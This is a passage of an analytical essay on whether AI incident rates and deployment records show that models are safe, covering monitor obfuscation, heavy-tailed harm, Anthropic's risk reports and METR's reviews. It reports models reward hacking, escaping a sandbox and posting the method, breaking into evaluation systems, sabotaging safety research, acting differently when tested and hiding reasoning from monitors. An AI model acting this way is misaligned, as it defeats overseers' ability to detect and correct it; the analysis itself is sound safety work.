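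This is a fair objection to treating the treacherous turn as an answer to all evidence. It has less force against the three-way example, where the assessor gives strategic misalignment a definite probability that evidence can change. A staged test that the model does not recognise could lower that probability, as could a reliable way of examining the model's internal workings. So could evidence that a particular model lacks the skills for long-term deception, which answers the self-driving car example. But Danaher is right that the clean record itself does not support suspicion. Almost all of the 2.4% comes from the 2% assumed at the start, which whoever proposed it has to defend.

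### Training and selecting on the measured incidents

An incident rate can become misleading even if no model is trying to deceive anyone, because developers use the rate to decide which models to release and how to train them.

The simplest problem is luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally safe versions of a model, each expected to have 10 incidents in testing. The best will typically have four or five. If the developer releases that version and reports its test result, the incident rate will seem to have halved even though nothing has improved. Testing the chosen version again on fresh tasks solves this problem.

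Fresh tasks do not help if the measurement consistently misses something. Suppose the priors in the example describe 1,000 candidate models, of which 900 are benign, 80 careless and 20 strategic. If the developer keeps only models with clean records, about 810 benign models, 4 careless ones and nearly all 20 strategic ones remain. If the developer repeated this selection ten times, and each type's chance of passing stayed the same, about 5% of the remaining models would be strategic, up from 2%.

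Training on the measured incidents can have a stronger effect than choosing among models, because it changes the models themselves. Suppose a model breaks rules 200 times per million tasks, and a monitor catches half of these violations. The developer trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor catches, and recorded violations fall from 100 to 10. If half of the 90 missing violations have stopped and the other half now take a form that the monitor misses, the true total has fallen from 200 to 155, which is less than a quarter, while recorded violations have fallen by 90%.

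Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) observed something like this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. An OpenAI model was cheating on programming tasks, and a second model, used as a monitor, could often detect this from plans to cheat in the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to cheat without writing out its plans, and the monitor caught much less of the cheating. The researchers recommend against applying strong training pressure directly to a model's written reasoning, even if this means giving up some improvement in behaviour.

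Developers can apply the same principle to incident rates by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to check the result. The developer will want to fix any serious failure such a monitor finds, but if they retrain the system until the monitor stops flagging it, the monitor is no longer an independent check.

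## Do fewer incidents mean less harm?

Even when an incident rate is accurate and has really fallen, a system may be doing more harm than before. The rate leaves out how much people use the system and how bad each incident is:

expected harm = exposure × incident rate × average severity

In the table below, one unit of harm might be an hour of someone's lost work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
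| Exposure | 10 million tasks | 50 million tasks |
| Incident rate | 50 per million tasks | 5 per million tasks |
| Number of incidents | 500 | 250 |
| Average severity | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Total harm | 500 units | 2,500 units |

The incident rate has fallen by 90% and the number of incidents has halved, but total harm is five times as high.

Harm per million tasks is 50 units in both columns, because the rise in severity exactly cancels the fall in the rate. A customer deciding whether to give the system one more task is therefore no worse off than before. A regulator would care more about total harm, though it should also consider the benefits of the 40 million extra tasks.

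### When a few incidents do most of the harm

Average severity is usually the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 incidents do 1 unit of harm and the other one, a disaster, does 10,000. The true average is about 11 units. But a record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of containing no disasters, and its average will then be 1. Most other records contain a single disaster and average about 101, which is far too high. The errors balance out over many records, but an assessor with only one short record will probably underestimate the average.

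A falling incident rate makes it even harder for an assessor to learn how severe incidents can be. If an average of one incident in 1,000 is a disaster, and the system goes from 1,000 incidents a year to 100, the chance that a year's record includes a disaster drops from 63% to 10%.

Severity is heavy-tailed when extreme incidents are much worse than typical ones and still common enough to matter. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident's severity exceeds x is

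P(severity > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible severity, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, an incident that reaches any given severity has a 1% chance of reaching ten times that severity. If α is 0.55, the chance is 28%.

When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average harm in a growing record of incidents tends to keep rising as larger ones occur. Real harm has a limit, which makes the average finite, but the average depends heavily on that limit. With α at 0.55 and a minimum of 1 unit, the average is about 27 units if the worst possible incident does 1,000 units of harm, and about 76 if it does 10,000. The median is between 3 and 4 units in both cases. A system that becomes capable of a much larger accident can therefore do nearly three times as much harm per incident on average, while its typical incidents look the same.

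### Nuclear accidents

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) reports a tail about this heavy in the costs of nuclear accidents. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million, per reactor per year, had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl in 1986. The median cost had also fallen, to less than a third of its level before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the tail had become much heavier, with α between 0.5 and 0.6.

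Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Preventing all 173 would have saved only about a sixth of the total.

The evidence that accidents became rarer is much stronger than the evidence about the most severe ones. Two disasters on this scale, if they occurred by chance at a constant rate, are consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. That range is too wide to show whether such disasters are becoming more or less likely. The study also came too soon after Fukushima to measure the effect of the reforms that followed.

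### The explosion at Texas City

Small and large accidents can also have different causes. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and ignited.

The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concluded that relying on this rate had given a false picture of how well the refinery controlled its major hazards. In a 2007 report, a panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, concluded that BP had made a similar mistake across its American refineries by taking improving injury rates as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases acceptably.

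Most workplace injuries are things like falls and strained backs. Handrails and better boots prevent some of them but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Explosions are also so rare that they add almost nothing to the injury rate until one happens.

The refinery did have a more useful record. The Chemical Safety Board found eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack between 1994 and 2004, and most start-ups had involved high liquid levels in the tower. The refinery had not investigated these events.

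### Do minor incidents predict major ones?

The releases at Texas City fit an older view that minor incidents are warnings of major ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing the small accidents would prevent the large ones in proportion.

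Some modern evidence supports this. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) found that less severe injuries helped to predict deaths in data from more than 25,000 American mining establishments.

The argument works best when minor and major accidents begin in the same way and differ in outcome only by luck. If a crane drops 330 loads and each has the same chance of hitting someone, halving the number of dropped loads should halve the deaths. But suppose the site averages one death a year from dropped loads and also has an explosion every ten years that kills 15 people. Halving the dropped loads would then nearly halve the number of incidents but reduce expected deaths by only 20%, from 2.5 a year to 2.

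The chance that a minor incident turns into a major one also has to stay the same. This condition is hard for AI models to meet, because the same mistake may lead to much more harm when a more capable model makes it.

There is better evidence that minor and major AI failures share causes. Much of it concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. The experiment in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 model-generated tasks to test whether training on low-stakes cheating carried over to high-stakes tasks, and the paper reports that it did. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Frequent petty cheating is therefore a reason to worry about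 a model, but a low rate is less informative because it doesn't show how bad the remaining failures could be.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

An AI model is well aligned to the extent that its aims and methods are the ones its developers and users intended. In its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned release by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

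Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the guide for harder, more dangerous climbs, so they may be in greater danger overall.

The company gives three reasons why the same could be true of Mythos Preview. A more capable model can do more damage when it pursues a bad goal or misunderstands a request, especially if it is very good at cybersecurity. It often solves problems in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow, which makes mistakes harder to catch. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more autonomy and watch it less. In the formula, all three can raise the average severity of an incident, and greater autonomy can also increase exposure.

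The measured rates were low:

| Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|
| Destructive action in a simulated production system | 0.3% of tests |
| Attempt to get past network restrictions during training | about 0.05% of episodes |
| Attempt to get around a restriction in internal use | under 0.01% of completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour in internal use | under 0.0002% of completions |

The two figures for internal use come mostly from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic saw no clear dishonesty of this kind in the final version. At these rates, 100 million completions could still include up to 10,000 attempts to get around restrictions and 200 clearly dishonest acts.

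Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. One researcher asked the model to stop a particular evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secure computer and contact the researcher running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

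Incidents became more common even though Mythos Preview was less likely than earlier models to use its tools recklessly. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to somewhat worse behaviour in early versions. This is close to the invented example, in which there were more failures overall despite a lower failure rate per task.

The claim about greatest risk is still a judgement about what could happen, and Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes several of the early incidents as fairly low-stakes but warns that similar tendencies in a more powerful model could be far more dangerous.

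The improvement in alignment was not quite uniform either. External testers placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage AI safety research to see whether they would continue. A later test version of Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Alignment can also worsen from one release to the next, as it did when the later Claude Mythos 5 scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

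Anthropic's tests before internal release also missed the most concerning behaviour. The company set aside 24 hours for testing before it let staff use the model widely as an agent, and later concluded that the tests had not pressured the model enough during long tasks. The worst incidents were rare and tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which were hard to imitate in automated tests. A test that covers only short, contained tasks can therefore give a low incident rate because it leaves out the tasks where the worst incidents happen.

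An incident's severity can depend on the model's surroundings as much as on the model. All four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts happened during evaluations built by the same partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same attacks would have harmed nobody if the network had been sealed, as Anthropic had intended.

### Putting severity into the score

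Tests of AI agents often report only how many tasks the agents completed or how often they broke a rule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also graded how serious the violations were. The Princeton study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

One set of tests simulated airline customer service. A language model reviewed each conversation for four kinds of violation, including unauthorised changes and incorrect charges, and rated each violation as low, medium or high in severity. The safety score follows a classical formulation of risk that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981:

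safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

The most recent models broke the rules much less often. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and the most common were incorrect charges and refunds. But severe violations still occurred, and Princeton's *Key Findings* warns that even infrequent ones could be a critical obstacle to using the agents. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

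Their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It counts a severe violation (weight 1) only four times as much as a minor one (weight 0.25). Suppose one agent commits ten minor violations in 100 tasks and another commits two severe ones. The first scores 0.975 and the second 0.98, so the second looks slightly safer. But if a severe violation does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the second agent does 20 times as much harm as the first.

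The tests were also too small to rule out rare disasters. The customer-service set had 26 tasks, and each model attempted each task five times. Even if a model had no severe violations in those 130 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. Repeating 26 tasks also gives weaker evidence than testing 130 different ones.

Estimates of total harm can depend heavily on how much weight each level of severity gets. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 user complaints about AI agents misbehaving, taken from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 38% of them minor, 17% significant and 3.4% severe, with most of the rest negligible. If a significant incident does 10 times as much harm as a minor one, and a severe incident 100 times as much, the severe incidents account for about 62% of the harm. If a severe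 incident does 1,000 times as much harm as a minor one, they account for 94%. Nobody has verified these reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the true percentages could be quite different, but an estimate of total harm would still depend mainly on the severe incidents, even though they are the smallest group.

### Comparing models by how often they cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of AI models. One of the tests in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Here are some of the results, including those that Faisal reports:

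| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best models are uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

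These rates are a useful guide for choosing a model for a particular job, because exposure will be the same whichever model is chosen and the severity of a typical cheat may be similar. They are less useful if the model with the lower rate gets more work or more authority. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so if people gave Astra 78 times as many tasks, the two would cheat about the same number of times. Astra would then do more harm if those tasks also gave it access to more valuable systems.

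The cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm each cheat does. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Losing the file might set that team back an afternoon or delay a product launch, but either way the incident would count as one run with cheating.

Models may also misbehave less in a benchmark than in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work on one task, but they suggest that cheating rates are becoming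 harder to compare across models.

Cheating does not seem to rise or fall consistently with capability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests, in which every model cheated some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 475 runs each, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

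Individual attempts could still differ greatly in severity. One model AISI tested wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

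## How do AI developers and their reviewers use deployment records?

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on the chance that its models will contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Each relies partly on a continuity argument, which uses the record of earlier models as evidence that a new one is safe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a requirement that would later apply to more capable models. They knew of no comparable document from another leading developer.

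The reports mainly concern coherent misaligned goals, which are unintended aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations while trying to avoid discovery. A model with such a goal might falsify the results of safety research or plant security flaws in Anthropic's code. Anthropic reports no sign of such a goal in any model it has released, so the question is how much evidence the lack of signs provides that no such goal exists.

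### A pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and called the risk very low but not completely negligible. The most relevant record came from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the public had used very widely and Anthropic's staff had used to write code on the company's research systems. Researchers inside and outside the company had also spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous aims in that model and had found no viable attempt at sabotage.

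Anthropic took "partial reassurance" from this. Sonnet 3.7 had schemed clumsily when testers tried to make it scheme, so if a moderately more capable successor were scheming, testing would probably have revealed it at some point. Sonnet 3.7's behaviour had also not changed in major ways between the company's tests and real use, which suggested that the tests were representative.

Anthropic also used the record to justify letting Sonnet 3.7 help run and score the tests of Opus 4. This makes the evidence less independent than it looks, because if Sonnet 3.7 had been secretly untrustworthy, both its own record and some of Opus 4's test results would have been misleading. Anthropic's main safeguard against this was dozens of hours of human review.

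Most of the case relied on Opus 4's limited abilities. It was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it could not reliably hide evidence of what it had done.

Under the pilot report's own limits, its argument would need to be reviewed if a new model had at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), if better pretraining had the same effect as a fivefold increase in computing power, or if the model's reasoning improved by about three months of progress at the early 2025 pace. These limits excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released when the report came out.

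### Two reports in February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 relied more on this argument, using it to support the first of three main claims. People had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, so widely and for such important work that a coherent misaligned goal would probably have produced warning signs, and nobody had seen any. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and capability, so Anthropic thought it very unlikely to have such a goal. A dramatic change in alignment between the two models seemed improbable, and Anthropic expected that it would have caught a smaller one.

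Anthropic added that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe. The argument works only if the predecessor had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs under close scrutiny. It can fail even for two very similar models if someone has tampered with the training data. Anthropic did not consider the argument sufficient without its tests of Opus 4.6 and evidence that the model could not have deceived the testers.

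Anthropic was not strictly required to write this report. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) introduced as a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, required a case about misalignment only for models that passed a certain threshold in automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but was finding this harder to establish with each model. Later that month, a new version of the policy required regular reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), again rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

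### A larger jump in April

In April Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applied the argument to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic considered both its best aligned and its riskiest. The update explains more plainly why a record with no signs of misaligned goals should count as evidence. Anthropic believed that its earlier models, up to and including Opus 4.6, lacked the skill to reliably hide a coherent misaligned goal during heavy use. If any of them had had such a goal, it would have slipped up and someone would have noticed. The absence of signs therefore suggested that Anthropic's training methods do not tend to produce such goals.

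The February report stressed how widely people used the earlier model, and the April update stressed what the earlier models could not do. The argument depends on both, because heavy use gives a model many chances to slip, but the record is informative only if the model is not skilled enough to avoid slipping.

Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been over their predecessors. Anthropic therefore gave the continuity argument less weight than before, but said it still provided some evidence.

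The same jump weakened a second line of evidence. Anthropic had deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal methods did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But the most advanced model it had tried this with was Claude Sonnet 4, and it was no longer confident that the finding would apply to much more capable models.

In the update, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company did not think these errors were dangerous at this level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

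### From "very low" to "low"

The rating for the next model, Claude Mythos 5, was still "very low" in June. Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary in the model's system card that had said "low".

In August it did become "low", in a report covering February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. By then Anthropic had disclosed three of the four break-ins described earlier.

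The August report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to undermine Anthropic's methods for overseeing them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the claims together pointed to a "very low" risk, but that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic did not conclude that any model had a dangerous goal, so the incidents seem to have raised the rating by making the company doubt its evidence.

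| Report | Main models | Weight given to earlier models' record | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Partial reassurance | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Supports one of three main claims | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Some evidence, but less than before | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | One of several arguments against hidden misalignment | Low |

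None of these ratings has a stated probability. In the pilot, Anthropic said it did not understand the possible routes to sabotage well enough to agree on one. The change in August could therefore mean that the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

### What METR made of the argument

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, has reviewed several of these reports. For the pilot, it saw an uncensored version and other unpublished evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had overstated parts of its case. It believed Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning about misaligned goals without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's evaluations. It still considered this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities, so METR was itself using a continuity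 argument to cover a gap in the test results.

METR also complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much it relied on continuity and how much on tests. It recommended that the company put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing.

Anthropic had reasoned that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, since people would then give it less access. METR replied that such a model might want to mislead researchers about the long-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity, which would corrupt the record the developer is extrapolating from. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into each new model, which were part of the evidence that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap.

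The review did lead Anthropic to revise one claim it had made to METR, that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure can teach a model to stop writing down its bad plans, as it did in OpenAI's experiment, so a lack of incriminating reasoning is weaker evidence than Anthropic first thought.

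METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and said it would have been less confident about the model without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. This argument differs from the argument from continuity because it uses the new model's own record. It probably deserves more weight for that reason, but nobody can use it to decide whether to release the model initially.

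The record from those weeks also looked a little better than the model's full history. Anthropic says an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the January break-in. This happened in an evaluation, so METR's point about public use still stands. But neither Anthropic's February report nor METR's reviews could take the break-in into account, because nobody had noticed it yet.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that a different part of Anthropic's February report, on the dangers of AI speeding up research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

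In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. It agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but judged the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment. This agreement is much less reassuring than it seems, because limited capability becomes a weaker reason to expect low risk with each new model. The continuity argument, by contrast, is supposed to show that the models have no dangerous goals, which could remain true of more capable ones.

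### An old record or a recent one?

The continuity argument requires an earlier model that was too unskilled to hide a misaligned goal and is similar to the new model. As models improve, it becomes harder to find one that meets both conditions. Opus 4 was unskilled enough for its clean record to count as evidence against such a goal, but it is now far behind the latest models. Mythos 5 is much closer to them but would be better at hiding a misaligned goal.

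A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose that, before looking at any record, an assessor gives every model a 10% chance of having a coherent misaligned goal. A benign model always leaves a clean record, and a misaligned one does so with probability h. The new model usually shares the old one's alignment, but with probability r it differs so much that the old record is irrelevant, and its chance of misalignment is again 10%. After a clean record for the old model, the chance that the new one is misaligned is

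(1 − r) × 0.1h / (0.1h + 0.9) + 0.1r

| | Old model would hide its goal 5% of the time | Old model would hide its goal 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that the record is irrelevant | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| 50% chance that the record is irrelevant | 5.3% | 7.6% |

If an earlier model is both unskilled at hiding and similar to the new one, its record lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 1.5%. The estimate falls only to 5.3% if the earlier model is old, unskilled at hiding and very different from the new one, and only to 5.7% if it is recent and skilled at hiding. These figures are invented, but the problem is general and would remain even if the records were perfectly accurate and much longer.

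A developer might try to avoid the problem by comparing each release with the one before it, from Opus 4 to the present. Small doubts then accumulate, as they do when regulators clear each medical device by comparing it with the last. If each of five comparisons independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 41% chance that at least one is.

The size of each increase in capability therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic was right to give the argument less weight in April. The August report's unreleased Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a smaller increase than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But a small overall increase can include a large one in the skill that matters most for sabotaging research. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi.

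### Would someone have noticed?

If nobody monitors a model, its record will contain no incidents even if it hides its misbehavior badly. Anthropic's premise is that signs of a coherent goal would have surfaced somewhere in an enormous amount of use, which can be true even if its monitoring is poor. Suppose monitors and users notice only 1% of a model's misaligned acts. A model that acts on its goal 300 times then has about a 5% chance of never being noticed, while one that acts seven times has a 93% chance.

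The four incidents that Anthropic found late took place in seven runs. They show that the premise does not extend to rare acts, however serious, though they do not refute it for a goal that a model pursues constantly. Anthropic partly concedes this in its reports, where it expresses less confidence about context-dependent misalignment, in which a model has a dangerous goal only in certain unusual situations.

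The calculation also assumes that each act has an independent chance of discovery. If a model misbehaved only where nobody was watching, 300 acts could be as hard to find as one. thezvi points out that the unusual situation that triggers a dangerous goal might be the model's confidence that it is not being tested.

His main objection is that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins until it went back to look for them, even though it argues that it would have noticed a serious problem in its logs. According to ai.rud.is, the August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. That classifier is meant to detect dangerous users and has little to do with misalignment, but it is another example of a safeguard that was not working as the company believed.

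In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked which models, dates and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs in the first search covered. Without those details, people outside the company can't calculate an incident rate for any particular model or tell whether the rate changed from one model to the next.

Deployment records may also be getting less extensive for the most capable models, where they matter most. The public had used Sonnet 3.7 extremely widely before Anthropic relied on its record. Mythos Preview went to a small group of outside customers, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, though staff used it heavily. Internal use is easier to monitor, and staff may report strange behaviour more readily than customers do. But it involves fewer people and a narrower range of work, and independent researchers can't study the model without access to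 it.

### What would count against the argument?

The pilot's list of limits is the best answer Anthropic has given, because the company stated in advance which findings would undermine the assumptions. Besides the fivefold increases in training, these findings included a new model failing tests of sabotage skills less than half as often as Opus 4, a new model doing much more of its reasoning outside readable text, and a model being used in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. A developer can check for all of these before anything goes wrong.

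It is harder to say which incidents would count against the conclusion. If the argument is right, models should behave in use much as they did in testing, but there have been exceptions. After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that in long conversations the model was too ready to encourage simulated users with serious delusions. The results of its first, smaller investigation had been mostly reassuring. Anthropic reasonably decided that this was unrelated to sabotage. It also thinks that the models in the break-ins were trying too hard to finish their tasks and had no hidden aims.

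Each of these explanations may be correct. But if every surprising incident is treated as a kind of misbehaviour that doesn't count against the argument, the record can only support it. Anthropic could guard against this by stating before the next report what kind or number of incidents would make it raise the rating. The August change shows that incidents can affect the rating, but Anthropic made that decision after seeing them.

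An incident can also raise the estimated risk without being evidence of a bad goal. If a break-in is equally likely from an overeager benign model and a misaligned one, it doesn't change the odds between them. But if it went unnoticed for months, the assessor should raise h, the chance that a misaligned model would have left a clean record. In the table above, raising h from 5% to 50% nearly quadruples the risk for a similar successor, from 1.5% to 5.7%. The delay in detection is therefore a good reason to raise a rating even if Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins is right.

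Discovering that a released model had hidden a goal through months of heavy use would do the most damage to the argument. The argument rests on the assumption that earlier models could not do this, so one confirmed case would cast doubt on the records of all models at least as capable. Anthropic does not expect to be able to rely on that assumption for long. In the pilot, it wrote that relatively near-future models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its assessments and safeguards.

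### Evidence about the new model itself

A developer can rely less on the records of earlier models by collecting one for the new model before release. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of the model working around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic's tests also found the model slightly worse aligned overall than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5. An assessor who assumed that Opus 5's record applied to Mythos 5.1 would have missed this decline.

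Other decisions depend mainly on what the new model can do. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out that it had critical cybersecurity capabilities. Earlier models without those capabilities could not have been misused in that way, so their deployment records could not have settled the question.

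## Can operation be widened step by step as the record grows?

A new system has no record of its own until people use it, and using it widely before then is risky. The usual solution is to start with a few users or vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this "confidence bootstrapping". They consider it "the only sure way of building up, gradually, evidence of sufficient safety", and they work out how fast use can expand.

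### The confidence horizon

Showing that a system's death rate is very low takes an impractical amount of driving. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask the easier question of how much longer the system can run before the chance of a mishap passes a chosen limit, such as 5%. They call that amount of operation the confidence horizon.

The assessor starts with some confidence P that the system has no dangerous design faults, and says nothing about how bad it is otherwise. Suppose it has now operated for an amount T without a mishap. If a faulty system would have had a chance x of surviving that long, the chance of a further kT without a mishap is

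(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

As in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor uses the value of x that gives the worst answer. If P is 92% and k is 5, that value is about 0.69 and the answer is 95%. An assessor who starts 92% confident can therefore allow five times as much operation as the record contains.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the allowance lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the fleet has already been operating. The table gives both multiples for a 5% limit.

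| Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Horizon, constant fleet | Horizon, steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 times the record | 1.45 times the time elapsed |
| 90% | 3 times | 1 times |
| 82% | 1 times | 0.41 times |
| 50% | 0.2 times | 0.10 times |

In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for two years. That is 120 vehicle-months, so the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

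Use of AI systems can grow much faster than this. The invented assistant in the first table of incident rates went from 2 million tasks a quarter to 30 million within a year, growing about 2.5-fold each quarter. At that pace, total use multiplies by six in about two quarters. Even with 92% initial confidence, the horizon would stay at about six months however long the clean record became.

### When the calculation holds

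The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and that early operation is a fair sample of later operation. One test car cannot visit every region where a future fleet will drive, and summer driving is a poor guide to winter driving. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it shows that the system has a dangerous fault.

The initial confidence is the hardest part to defend. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible for a simple, well-verified safety system in a factory or mine, but not for a car on public roads. For a car, an assessor might instead be 80% confident that it has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. With that confidence and a 10% limit on the chance of a mishap, one test car that completes a month safely would justify running three cars the next month. This approximation works only for about the first million kilometres,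 because beyond that even a car that good has a noticeable chance of an accident.

The formula also sets the horizon at five times the existing record, which is zero for a system that has not yet operated, so something other than operating experience has to justify the first step.

### Who bears the risk of the early steps?

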